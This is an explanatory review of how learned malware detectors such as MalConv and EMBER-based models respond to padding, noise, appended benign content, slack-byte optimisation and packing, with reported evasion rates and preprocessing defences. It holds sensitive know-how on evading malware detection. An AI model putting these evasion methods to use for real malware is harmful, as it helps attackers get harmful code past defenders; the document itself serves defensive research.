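# How causal and correlational features in learned malicious-code detectors hold up under adversarial padding and noise

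## What learned detectors read and what attackers can change

Malicious software, or malware, is code that steals, damages or takes control without the owner's consent. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts extracted by hand from known samples. A small change to a file can defeat a signature, and the number of new files outgrew what analysts could examine. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus products, processes about 1.8 million samples a day. Learned detectors now do part of this work. They label code as malicious or benign using a model fitted to labelled examples, and they can flag files that no analyst has examined.

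Learned detectors take as input features, which are measured properties of a program. Statistical features record the presence, count or distribution of tokens, bytes or header values, whether or not these affect execution. Execution-tied features describe what the program does or would do when run, such as a system call (a request to the operating system) or a flow of data between two calls. To get a malicious program past a detector, an attacker can often leave the harmful part alone and surround it with irrelevant content, which takes little effort. Researchers disagree about the best defense. Some would build detectors on features that the attack needs, some prefer statistics that are easy to compute, and others hold that the model's training and structure matter more than the choice of features.

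### From file to verdict

*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector as two functions applied in turn. Feature extraction turns a file z into a list of numbers, the feature vector x = φ(z). A classification function f turns that vector into a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the file is malicious. The detector labels the file malicious if f(x) reaches a threshold τ, and benign otherwise. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its scores on labelled examples match the labels as closely as possible.

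Drebin, an early detector for Android apps, represents each app as a vector of 1s and 0s. Each position records whether the app has a particular property, such as permission to send text messages or a call that retrieves the phone's identifier. Current vectors hold more detail. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) released a feature format that describes a Windows program with 2,568 numbers, including a histogram of byte values, matches for 76 string patterns, header fields, imported functions and details of the digital signature. Other detectors learn their own features instead of using a hand-made list. MalConv, a neural network, learns them from up to about two million raw bytes.

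In *Machine Learning (In) Security*, Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) distinguish three stages of the data: the raw file, the attributes extracted from it (such as a log or a table of header values) and the features computed from those attributes. Information is lost at each stage, and no model can recover what extraction has discarded.

A feature's name can also be misleading. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Windows detector of the same name that classifies programs by their "API sequences". An API is a set of functions that the operating system offers to programs. The scanner takes the functions listed in a file's import table, keeps up to 512 of them in table order, and passes them to a neural network with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the order in which functions are declared, but the running program may call them in a different order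 or never call some of them, so the sequence is a statistical feature despite its name.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Features come from two kinds of analysis. *FDM* (2026) defines static analysis as examining a program's structure and metadata without executing it. Dynamic analysis means running the program in a controlled environment, usually a virtual machine or "sandbox", and recording its behaviour, including the files it opens, the network connections it makes and the memory it allocates. The ordered record of one run is called an execution trace.

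Static analysis is fast and needs few resources. Dynamic analysis needs more time and equipment, but Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that malware cannot easily hide its harmful part once that part is active. But they add that malware can check whether it is being monitored and keep its harmful part inactive. A run may also execute only a fraction of the code.

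Static and dynamic analysis can each produce both statistical features and features tied to execution. Static analysis can recover which function calls which, and sometimes where a value goes. A sandbox report contains file names, domain names and other strings that may have nothing to do with the harm. Kamol and colleagues represented each of 858,859 Android apps in three ways, with 2,390 static features, 17,483 features from sandbox reports and 2,793 features from the function call graph, which they obtained without running the apps.

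### How researchers measure detection

A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign files it labels malicious, and its detection rate is the share of malicious files it labels malicious. Lowering the threshold τ raises both, so researchers usually report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 1%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the model released with EMBER2024 detects 94.48% of malicious test files at a 1% false positive rate. The model's detection rate is much lower on a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files, all of which the antivirus products on VirusTotal had at first missed.

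Brahimi and colleagues give a false positive figure of 2.0% for Delphi Scanner, which is its 758 false alarms divided by all 38,073 test files. The false positive rate is defined over benign files only, so it should be 758 divided by 19,037, or 4.0%.

Researchers commonly measure attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of previously detected malicious samples that escape detection after modification. If a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files and 45 of those 90 escape once modified, the rate is 50%, because the calculation excludes the ten files the detector missed from the start.

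A single success rate doesn't show how much the attacker had to change, so *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) plots a curve for each of 30 Windows detectors. The curve shows the share of modified malicious files the detector still catches as the number of bytes the attacker may change rises, from small edits to megabytes of injected content. The robustness score is the area under the curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. MalConv has a robustness score of 0.18, despite an F1 score of 0.99 on unmodified test files (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, and 1 is perfect).

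The choice of test files affects results even without an attacker. In an in-distribution test, the training and test files come from the same source and period. In an out-of-distribution test, the test files come from a different source, which *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) calls covariate shift, or are newer, which it calls temporal shift. Ceschin and colleagues warn that mixing periods inflates results, since the model then trains on examples of threats that a deployed detector would not yet have met. EMBER2024 avoids this by using its first 52 weeks of files for training and its last 12 for testing.

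Detection performance can fall sharply over time. In the Android data of Kamol and colleagues, a model built from decision trees had an F1 score of 91.6 out of 100 with static features on in-distribution apps. Its average fell to 40.3 on somewhat later apps and 35.7 on much later ones. With features from sandbox reports, the same model went from 85.2 to 34.7 and then 25.3. The spread around the later averages is 20 to 32 points, so the evidence that performance fell steeply with both kinds of feature is much stronger than the evidence for ranking one above the other. Nobody had modified these apps to defeat the model. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector, is a different and usually harder test.

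### Why programs differ from images

Much of the theory of attacks on learned models was developed for images. The attacker can change each pixel value freely between 0 and 255, but keeps the total change small so that a person still recognises the picture. Many defences therefore guarantee that small changes will not alter the model's classification.

For malware, by contrast, the size of a change hardly matters to the attacker, as Gimenez and colleagues argue, because the victim never inspects the file's bytes. A program can grow by several megabytes and steal passwords exactly as before, but changing a few bytes in the wrong place can stop it from running. Li and colleagues give the example of an Android app, which must declare in its manifest any permission it uses. Deleting the declaration causes an error when the app runs.

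Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize this difference in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to the feature vector x that makes the detector label x + δ benign. A problem-space attack looks for a transformation T of the file z that makes the detector label T(z) benign. For images, the two attacks are nearly the same because an attacker can set each pixel independently. For programs, the mapping φ from files to vectors generally has no inverse, since many different files share one vector and some vectors belong to no working program.

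Changes to a file also bring others with them. Adding a call to a program may require valid parameters for the call and the libraries that it depends on, and these show up in the vector too. Pierazzi and colleagues name them side-effect features, η, so that the detector receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

instead of the intended x + δ. The side effects can push the score in either direction, and the attacker usually cannot compute them in advance.

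Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack. It must use only transformations available to the attacker, preserve what the program does, produce a program that looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive preprocessing such as the removal of dead code. They prove that a successful feature-space attack, within the limits these conditions place on the vector, is necessary but not sufficient for a problem-space attack, which alters the file itself. If no permitted alteration of the vector changes the detector's verdict, no permitted alteration of the file will. However, a vector alteration that changes the verdict may not correspond to any permitted alteration of the file, so an experiment that alters only vectors can make a detector look weaker than it is.

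It is hard to establish whether a modified program still works. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests, and their results depend on how strict the tests are. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 100 apps produced by an earlier attack method. All 100 passed a basic installation test, but when the researchers ran 50 of them and compared them with the originals, call by call, only 8 still behaved as before. The researchers also multiplied another earlier method's 84% success rate against Drebin by the share of apps that still functioned, which gave an estimated rate of 48%. This correction assumes that broken apps evade detection about as often as working ones, which may not be true, but an uncorrected rate counts broken apps as successes.

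Failures are rarer in some recent work on Windows. In *PhantomCall* (2026), 147 of 1,706 modified files (8.6%) failed a test of preserved behaviour. *Tarallo* (2025) ran original and modified malware five times each in a sandbox and found the function intact in 89% of cases. The paper notes that some of the remaining differences might be ordinary variation between runs, which a single run of each program would not show.

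### Padding, noise, rewriting and packing

Padding is content added to a program or its trace that leaves the malicious function intact. It raises some counts and can lower proportions without removing anything. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a histogram of the bytes in readable strings. An attacker may find it difficult to delete strings, but can reduce any given byte's share by adding strings made of other bytes.

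Padding can affect a verdict only if it changes something the detector reads. Brahimi and colleagues tested Delphi Scanner against three kinds of modification, with 100 files for each. One kind added harmless entries to the import table. The other two changed the file's header region or enlarged its sections, and left the imports as they were. The classifier takes only the imports as input, so its score on those 200 files could not change, and only the 100 files with added imports test the classifier.

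Noise is random or irrelevant variation that nobody has chosen against a particular detector, such as the variation between sandbox runs in *Tarallo*. Researchers also create noise by randomly changing feature values. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) reports tests with this synthetic noise separately from tests on rewritten programs. The separation is sound because a randomly changed feature vector may not correspond to any working program. Random changes are also unlikely to produce the combination that degrades a detector most, so resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

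Rewriting replaces part of a program with something equivalent. If an attacker replaces a call to one system function with a call to another that does the same job, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one. Padding alone cannot lower a count, and a defence designed only against additions will not cover rewriting that does.

Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. According to *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026), packing a Windows file changes its import table and the randomness of its sections, and may remove some metadata. Static features therefore shift together while the program's behaviour stays the same. Developers also pack legitimate software to make it smaller or protect it from copying. But packed files in training collections are disproportionately malicious, so a model can achieve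 high accuracy by detecting packing.

Mohammed and Zhang approximated a trained detector with a small decision tree and examined by hand the features that the tree ranked highest. They judged that 85–90% of those features were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of strings, with no connection to malicious behaviour. Their data were an extreme case because all the malware was packed. In the first of their six experiments, none of the benign files were packed, so the presence of packing alone would have separated the classes perfectly. In the last experiment, all the benign files were packed too, but artifacts still dominated the ranking. The presence of packing could no longer separate the classes, so the model had learned other incidental differences.

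### Which features the harm depends on

A feature that predicts the label in the training data but plays no part in the harm is a shortcut, or spurious correlation. Shortcuts can be identified by changing the feature while holding the rest of the program fixed. The link between feature and harm is causal if the harm stops and correlational if it continues. Brahimi and colleagues came close to running this experiment for packing when they collected 106 packed malware files and unpacked each one. The packed and unpacked versions do the same damage, so packing does not make them malicious.

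Here, a feature is "causal" if it contributes to the harm a program does to its victim, not merely to the detector's score. Padding changes the score, which is why attackers use it, but that does not make it causal in this sense. A conserved feature is one that the attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malicious function. Such features are the most attractive kind to build a detector on.

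Features tied to execution are more likely to be causal than statistical ones, but they are not always causal. *Trident* (2026) argues that attackers can change static features without changing behaviour, whereas it is much harder to change behaviour and still do the intended harm. It also cites a detailed analysis in which many models trained on behavioural features had learned spurious correlations. A program may do many things when it runs that play no part in the damage. Conversely, a token can matter a great deal if it names a function that the attack has to call.

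### A toy program

An invented example illustrates these differences. A script has 100 tokens, each a name, number, operator or punctuation mark. It reads a stored credential, such as a saved password, and sends it to a remote machine. Four suspicious tokens, `open_store`, `read_secret`, `connect` and `send`, each name a call and appear once. The other 96 tokens are ordinary. Four kinds of feature describe the script as follows.

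| Feature | Value for the toy script |
|---|---|
| Token presence | 1 for each of the four suspicious tokens |
| Token frequency | 1/100 for each suspicious token, 4/100 for the four together |
| Call sequence | `open_store`, `read_secret`, `connect`, `send` |
| Data dependence | `send` transmits the value that `read_secret` returned |

The first two rows are statistical features, and the last two are execution-tied. A data dependence is a link between two operations in which the second uses a value the first produced. Suppose someone edits one ordinary token so that `send` transmits a fixed greeting instead of the credential. The presence and frequency of the four suspicious tokens and the order of the calls stay the same, but the dependence between `read_secret` and `send` disappears, so the code no longer steals the credential.

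## How content that never runs changes a statistical detector's verdict

Padding can change a statistical detector's verdict by reducing the suspicious content's share of the whole or by adding features that the model associates with benign software. The toy script, which has 100 tokens and four suspicious calls, illustrates both effects with simple arithmetic.

### Scoring the toy script

A linear model multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. In this example, a total above zero means malicious and a total below zero means benign.

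Suppose that a frequency model uses a single feature, the share of suspicious tokens, with a weight of 100 and a bias of −2. The original script scores

100 × 4/100 − 2 = 2

and the model labels it malicious. The attacker then adds 900 neutral tokens in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the script. The four suspicious tokens are still there, but they are now four in 1,000, and the score becomes

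100 × 4/1,000 − 2 = −1.6

The model now labels the script benign, although the script still steals the credential. With n neutral tokens added, the score is 400/(100 + n) − 2. This reaches zero at n = 100, so doubling the script's length removes the whole margin. Further padding lowers the score, but never below the bias of −2. The attacker can use any neutral text and does not need to know the weight.

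A presence model records only whether each token occurs. It gives each of the four suspicious tokens a weight of +1.5 and also has a bias of −2, so the original script scores 4 × 1.5 − 2 = 4. Neutral tokens have a weight of zero, and adding 900 of them leaves the score at 4, as would adding 900,000. But suppose that ten other tokens were common in the benign training scripts and each has a weight of −0.5. If the attacker adds all ten, the score falls to

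4 − 10 × 0.5 = −1

Nine tokens would have been enough, since eight bring the score to exactly zero. Adding the same token twice has no effect because the feature is already 1. The attacker therefore has to find different tokens with negative weights, either by examining the model or by guessing from benign scripts. A presence model with no negative weights would not have this weakness, and monotone detectors are based on this idea.

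### Histograms, pooling and input limits

Detectors for compiled programs have features that behave in much the same way. The EMBER feature format includes a byte histogram, which Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, describe as the count of each byte value divided by the total number of bytes. If a file has L bytes with histogram h, and someone appends M bytes with histogram g, the new histogram is

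h′ = (L × h + M × g) / (L + M)

If 600 KB of benign content is appended to a 200 KB program, three-quarters of the counts in the file's byte histogram come from the benign content. Appending random bytes instead makes the histogram flatter, with all 256 values closer to equally common. Compressed and encrypted data have nearly the same flat histogram, so random padding can make a file look more like packed malware. Trailing bytes don't change many other EMBER features, including the imported functions, so the effect on the verdict depends on how heavily the model weights the features that do change.

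MalConv, the neural network that works on raw bytes, is closer to the presence model. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) traces its weakness to a step called max pooling. MalConv divides up to 2 MB of a file into as many as 4,195 windows of 500 bytes. It applies 128 filters to every window, and each filter has learned to respond to a certain pattern. Max pooling keeps only the strongest response of each filter and discards its location. The network classifies the file from these 128 numbers, so at most 128 windows can affect the result.

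Appended content matters only if it produces a stronger response in some filter than anything in the original file. For each filter,

new value = max(original value, strongest response in the padding)

Adding content can only raise MalConv's filter responses, apart from a small complication with the filler it places after short files. The verdict can still move towards benign, because the network may have learned to treat a strong response in some filters as a sign of benign software. Well-chosen bytes may have this effect, but ordinary added content is unlikely to.

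Many networks read only the beginning of a file, up to a set limit, so anything past that limit has no effect on the score. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that reads 100 KB and a version of MalConv that reads 1 MB. Padding did little against the 100 KB network because most of it fell outside the limit. Changes near the start of the file were much more effective, although they altered only about 2% of what the network read. The limit therefore protects against trailing content, but it also prevents the network from reading harmful code further into the file.

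Some models sample a file instead. Magika, a Google model that identifies file types within a larger malware-detection system, reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end. Appending content replaces the final block and moves the middle one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of malicious files. The experiment gave the attacker full access to the model and ignored practical constraints, and the errors were about file type, not whether a file was malicious. It still shows how much influence each byte can have when a model reads so few.

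### Why training produces these weights

Training rewards a model for using any feature that separates the malicious files from the benign ones in the collection, whether or not that feature causes harm. The two groups usually differ in many incidental ways, because they come from different authors who use different tools and distribute their programs through different channels.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found that almost any feature could separate malicious from benign files in a collection of 184,103 Windows files. A byte histogram alone reached an AUC of 0.990, and MalConv reached 0.999993. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

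Canale then replaced the benign test files with 3,634 programs built with Microsoft's compiler, which had produced none of the benign training files. MalConv's AUC fell to 0.958, and it scored 18% of these harmless programs above 0.999. At a threshold that limited false alarms to 1%, it detected no malware. A version that reads whole files did no better, so the input limit was not the cause. MalConv had apparently learned to recognise the tools behind its benign training files and gave high scores to programs built with unfamiliar ones. A decision-tree model using EMBER features kept an AUC of 0.9996 on the same test, which shows that statistical features differ in how well they carry over to new software.

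Datasets for other operating systems also contain shortcuts. In Canale's Linux collection, 61% of benign programs were position-independent, meaning they can run from any address in memory, but only 0.85% of malicious ones were. On macOS, 65% of the malware in the training period were universal binaries, which hold versions for two kinds of processor in one file, while none of the benign programs were. A model using header features scored an AUC of 0.999 in validation. Its AUC fell to 0.54 on the newest two weeks of files, in which only 17% of the malware was universal, although no attacker had tried to deceive it.

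Mohammed and Zhang show how one shortcut can replace another. In their first experiment, with unpacked benign files and packed malware, the top feature in four of five runs was the string "QQSV", which is how a routine sequence of instructions from Microsoft's compiler appears when read as text. The string occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files but in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones, because packing hides such traces. After the researchers added packed benign files, byte sequences from digital certificates became the top features. In one run, the leading sequence appeared in 2,789 benign files and 180 malicious ones. A different type of model trained on the same files relied on the same kinds of feature, which suggests that the shortcuts came from the data.

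Whether a shortcut feature suggests benign or malicious software depends on the dataset. Traces of Microsoft's compiler indicated benign software in Mohammed and Zhang's data, but Canale's MalConv model often gave benign programs built with that compiler very high maliciousness scores.

Unused parts of a file, its metadata and the way it was packed can also identify its origin. Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* that compilers leave gaps between the sections of a program and that the values in those gaps can depend on the compiler. Header values such as the timestamp may also be similar in malware of the same kind and period, though the program does not need them to work. When Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 benign programs with a common tool, both detectors they tested scored the programs as more malicious.

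Shortcuts that indicate benign software are particularly useful to an attacker because adding them is less likely to break the program than removing signs of malice. A byte-sequence feature records only that certain bytes are present, not whether they belong to a valid certificate or to code that runs. Those that indicate benign software act like the ten tokens with negative weights in the toy example.

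### How much networks rely on unused bytes

*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) found that MalConv gave weight to parts of Windows files that don't affect what the program does. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) calculated how much such parts contribute to a network's output.

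They used integrated gradients, a method that divides responsibility for a score among the inputs. It starts from a baseline, here an empty file made up entirely of filler, and moves in small steps to the real file. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each input. The attribution of input i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average sensitivity of the score to input i

where x is the real file, b is the baseline, and both are in the numerical form that the network uses for bytes. Perasso and colleagues averaged over 50 steps.

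They then added up the attributions in four regions of each file: the DOS header, which is kept for compatibility with an old operating system; the slack bytes that fill gaps between sections; the overlay, which is anything after the last section and is where padding usually goes; and the code, defined as the first section marked as executable. A region's share was the sum of its squared attributions divided by the same sum for the whole file. Squaring gives extra influence to a few strongly weighted bytes.

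The test set had 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven families, and 210 benign files from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The two networks were MalConv, which reads 1 MB, and BBDNN, a deeper network that reads 100 KB. Both had already been trained on the EMBER collection.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% | 0% |
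| MalConv | Malicious | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% | 0% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 0% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% | 0% |

Code received the largest share of the attribution in every case. In benign files, slack bytes, which never run, received about a quarter of the attribution for MalConv and two-fifths for BBDNN, but their shares were much smaller in malicious files. The rest fell on parts of the files that the researchers did not single out.

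Perasso and colleagues summarised each network by subtracting the shares of the three irrelevant regions from the share of the code. The result was 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, where a positive number means that code outweighs the other three together. These averages hide a large difference between the two kinds of file. For BBDNN, the shares in the table give 0.41 for malicious files but only 0.05 for benign ones. (Their average is 0.23, slightly below the published figure.)

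The study is small and presented as preliminary. All the benign files came with one operating system, so the slack result may partly reflect how Microsoft builds programs. The comparison also does not account for the networks' different input limits or the size of each region. The zero for the overlay is weak evidence that the networks ignore trailing content, since most of the files were longer than 1 MB and their overlays would have been beyond the networks' input limits.

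A large share for code does not prove that a network has learned to recognise harmful behaviour. "QQSV" appears in the code section, so a network that relied on it would score high on this measure.

Perasso and colleagues also did not test evasion, which differs from attribution because a network may give weight to slack bytes and still reach the same verdict after they change. When Abusnaina and colleagues filled the gaps between sections with random values, MalConv's detection rate fell only from 46.9% to 46.6%. Suciu and colleagues instead optimised the slack bytes against MalConv, and up to 15% of detected files evaded the version trained on EMBER. The network was sensitive to those bytes, but an attacker had to choose their values to benefit from it.

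### Random, benign and optimised padding

Padding experiments use random bytes, bytes copied from benign programs, or bytes optimised to lower a particular detector's score. Random bytes are noise, and optimised bytes are an adaptive attack. Benign bytes fall in between because an attacker can copy them blindly or test which bytes lower the score.

The early results differed sharply. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) reported that adding 10,000 optimised bytes to each file, less than 1% of MalConv's input, lowered its accuracy by more than 50%. Suciu and colleagues implemented the same attack later that year, and none of their modified files evaded detection. One difference was that their MalConv padded short files with a special symbol, whereas the earlier version used zeros.

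Suciu and colleagues then tried a different optimisation method on three versions of MalConv, trained on 8,598, 900,000 and 12.5 million files. They took 400 malicious files that the detector caught and appended up to 10,000 bytes to each. Canale ran a similar test in 2026 with 1,000 files and a newly trained MalConv. The table gives the attack success rates for the most padding used in the earlier study and for 10 KB in Canale's. Canale's figure for benign bytes is an exception and covers all the sizes tested.

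| MalConv version | Random bytes | Benign bytes | Optimised bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suciu and colleagues, 8,598 training files | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Suciu and colleagues, 900,000 training files | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| Suciu and colleagues, 12.5 million training files | 0% | 1% | 71% |
| Canale | 0% | 0–1% | 16.8% |

Random bytes never worked, even when Canale appended 100 KB. This is expected with max pooling, because random windows seldom produce a strong response in any filter. Benign bytes did little better, except against the model with the smallest training set, which had probably memorised sequences from its few benign examples.

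Optimised bytes, by contrast, became more effective as the training set grew. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data learns more about byte sequences, which a one-step optimisation can then exploit. The effect was specific to the model under attack, and at most two of 400 files that evaded one version also evaded another.

Canale's much lower figure may not reflect progress, because the malicious and benign files in that collection were so easy to tell apart that small amounts of padding may have had little chance of changing the verdict. The same MalConv failed badly on benign programs from an unfamiliar compiler, so resistance to padding does not show that a detector has learned what makes a program harmful. MalConv also did poorly in the tests by Ponte and colleagues, which allowed far larger changes.

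Results for one type of change can vary just as widely between trained copies of MalConv, so success against one copy is evidently a poor guide to success against another. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites an earlier attack that altered only the DOS header and evaded MalConv more than 86% of the time. Canale measured an evasion rate of 0.1% for a DOS-header attack. In Canale's model, the header received only 0.8% of the attribution, as measured by a simpler method than integrated gradients, so the attack had little to exploit.

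Detectors that use proportions have a different weakness. Abusnaina and colleagues appended content from Windows system files to 3,000 malicious programs, without optimising it against any detector, and fixed the false positive rate at 1%. A model using EMBER features caught 54.5% of the programs before the change and 2.4% afterwards. The detection rate of a network that treats a file's bytes as pixels in a fixed-size image fell from 52.2% to 0.8%, while MalConv's went from 46.9% to 47.9%. The starting rates are low partly because the researchers removed near-duplicates and tested on malware newer than the training files. The added content sharply reduced detection by the two models that summarise or rescale the whole file, but not by MalConv, which keeps only its strongest responses.

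MalConv loses this advantage once the attacker can select the content. Demetrio and colleagues used an algorithm that chose pieces of benign programs based on the detector's outputs, with a limit of about 500 queries per file. MalConv detected 69% of unmodified malware, and a decision-tree model with EMBER features detected 95%. With more than 900 KB of selected content appended to each file, the rates fell to 6% and 28%. When the algorithm gave more weight to keeping files small, it added about 300 KB, and the rates were 63% and 52%. Random bytes had almost no effect on either model.

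Placing the selected content in new sections, which also changes the file's section table, lowered the decision-tree model's detection rate further, to 14%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* cites a similar result for this method, a 74% evasion rate against EMBER, and a 99% evasion rate for a reinforcement-learning attack that combines many kinds of change.

Commercial products reacted less uniformly. Demetrio and colleagues submitted 200 malicious files to VirusTotal, where an average of 46.6 out of 70 antivirus products detected each file. Adding 50 KB of random bytes reduced the average to 40.8, and adding sections optimised against the decision-tree model reduced it to 34.5. One product's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 85.5% with random bytes and to 30.5% with optimised sections. Another's fell from 85% to 46% with random bytes, and optimised sections lowered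 it barely any further. That product may have relied partly on exact matches with known files, which any change would defeat. Random padding can therefore weaken some products that contain a learned detector, even though many learned detectors withstand it.

### Removing unused content before classification

If padding never runs, a detector could delete it before computing features. Pierazzi and colleagues anticipated this defense when they required realistic attacks to survive preprocessing. Abusnaina and colleagues tested three preprocessing steps. Padding removal cuts off trailing bytes that do not belong to any part of the file listed in its headers. Stripping removes header and debugging information that the program can run without. Resetting overwrites the gaps between sections with a fixed value. The team trained a new version of each detector on files preprocessed in the same way.

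The following table shows the share of malware detected at a 1% false positive rate, with and without padding removal.

| Detector | Unmodified files, no removal | Padded files, no removal | Padded files, with removal | Added sections, no removal | Added sections, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER features | 54.5% | 2.4% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 39.0% |
| Image network | 52.2% | 0.8% | 49.4% | 31.6% | 44.8% |
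| MalConv | 46.9% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 31.2% | 34.6% |

Removing trailing bytes returns the detectors to within a few points of their original performance because they again receive nearly the same input. Some commercial products also benefited. One detected 82.2% of the original malware and 69.2% after padding, but 90.2% once the researchers removed trailing content before submitting the files. The improvement over the original figure suggests that some of the malware already carried content that interfered with detection.

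The other steps reduce detection more. Stripping makes changes to the removable header information irrelevant, but it also deletes information that helped the detector on ordinary files. The EMBER model's detection rate on unmodified malware fell from 54.5% to 33.2% with stripping alone and to 24.5% with all three steps. Much of its accuracy had evidently come from details that an attacker can easily change. Even padding removal needs care, since trailing bytes are not always padding. Mohammed and Zhang found their certificate sequences in the overlay, and a rule that deleted everything after the last section would also delete the evidence that a known publisher had signed the file.

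Added sections are harder to deal with because they appear in the file's section table like any other section, and no simple rule identifies them as irrelevant. Abusnaina and colleagues conclude that preprocessing cannot counter this change, although their figures show a partial recovery after padding removal, especially for the image network. None of the three detectors regained its original performance. Deciding whether a section matters requires analyzing how the program uses it, which takes far more time than checking where the file should end.

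In the toy script, a filter that deletes comments would remove the 900 neutral tokens and bring the frequency score back from −1.6 to 2. If the tokens were in an unused function instead, the filter would first have to establish that nothing calls it. No method can do this for every program, and it is especially hard when a program constructs function names as it runs.

Another limit of filtering is that defenders can clean up a particular kind of change only after discovering it, as Demetrio, Coull and colleagues point out in *Adversarial EXEmples*. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), defences against edits to raw bytes have matured, and more recent attacks add instructions that have no net effect but alter the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions can run. Because the computer executes the added instructions, a filter that removes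 only unused content leaves them in place.

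## The view that detectors should rely on features the attack needs

Instead of trying to remove added content, a defender can leave it in place and restrict the detector to features that the attacker cannot cheaply change. The argument for this approach has three premises:

1. The attacker must keep the harm, since a program that no longer steals or damages anything is of no use to them.
2. Some features are necessary to the harm, so changing them ends it.
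3. A detector that relies only on necessary features gives the same verdict whatever the attacker changes elsewhere.

If all three hold, the attacker can escape detection only by finding a new way to cause the harm, which takes far more work than adding padding.

The third premise is a matter of logic. Suppose that every working modification of a file leaves a set of features S unchanged, and that the classification function f depends only on S. Then f receives the same input before and after the modification, and its score cannot move. Gimenez and colleagues define robustness more loosely and require only that a malicious verdict never turns benign. For every file z′ that the attacker can make from z,

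f(φ(z)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(z′)) ≥ τ

The definition depends on which changes the attacker can make. A detector may be robust against someone who can only add content to a finished program and fail against someone who has the source code.

The main disagreements are over the second premise and over whether the features an attack needs also distinguish malware from legitimate software. The toy script needs `connect` and `send` to send a credential to a remote machine, but a chat program needs the same two calls to deliver a message.

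### Conserved, invariant and causal features

Researchers describe the features they want as conserved, invariant or causal, but these terms mean different things. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call a feature conserved if changing it alone breaks the malicious function. In the toy script, the presence of `read_secret` is conserved because the script has nothing to send without that call.

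The words "on its own" weaken the definition. If the system also offers a call named `read_secret_ex` that does the same job, an attacker can replace one call with the other. This changes two features at once, and the script still steals the credential. Features that are each conserved can therefore change together, but the argument above depends on features that stay the same under every modification that keeps the attack working.

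An invariant feature keeps the same relation to the label under different conditions, which researchers call environments. These may be periods, places or sources of data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the condition for a representation Φ, meaning the values that a model computes from its raw input. For any two environments e and e′, and any value h that occurs in both,

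E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

If the label Y is 1 for malicious programs and 0 for benign ones, each side is the share of malware among programs whose representation is h.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, give a separate definition for Android apps. They write r(f, S) for the share of apps in a set S that have feature f. The feature is temporally invariant if, in every later period t,

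|r(f, Sₜ) − r(f, S₀)| ≤ ε and |r(f, Sₜ⁺) − r(f, Sₜ⁻)| ≥ δ

where S₀ is the training set, Sₜ⁺ and Sₜ⁻ are the malicious and benign apps of period t, and ε and δ are limits that the researcher chooses. The feature must remain about as common as it was in training, and it must remain much more common in one class than in the other.

Both definitions are sensitive to the share of malware in a collection. For example, a feature might appear in 80% of malicious apps and 10% of benign apps. If malware makes up 10% of the collection, 17% of all apps have the feature, and 47% of those are malicious. If malware makes up 30%, the figures are 31% and 77%. The feature could fail both tests even though neither class has changed. This shift is realistic, because malware made up 10% of Zheng and colleagues' apps from 2014 and 30% of those from 2015.

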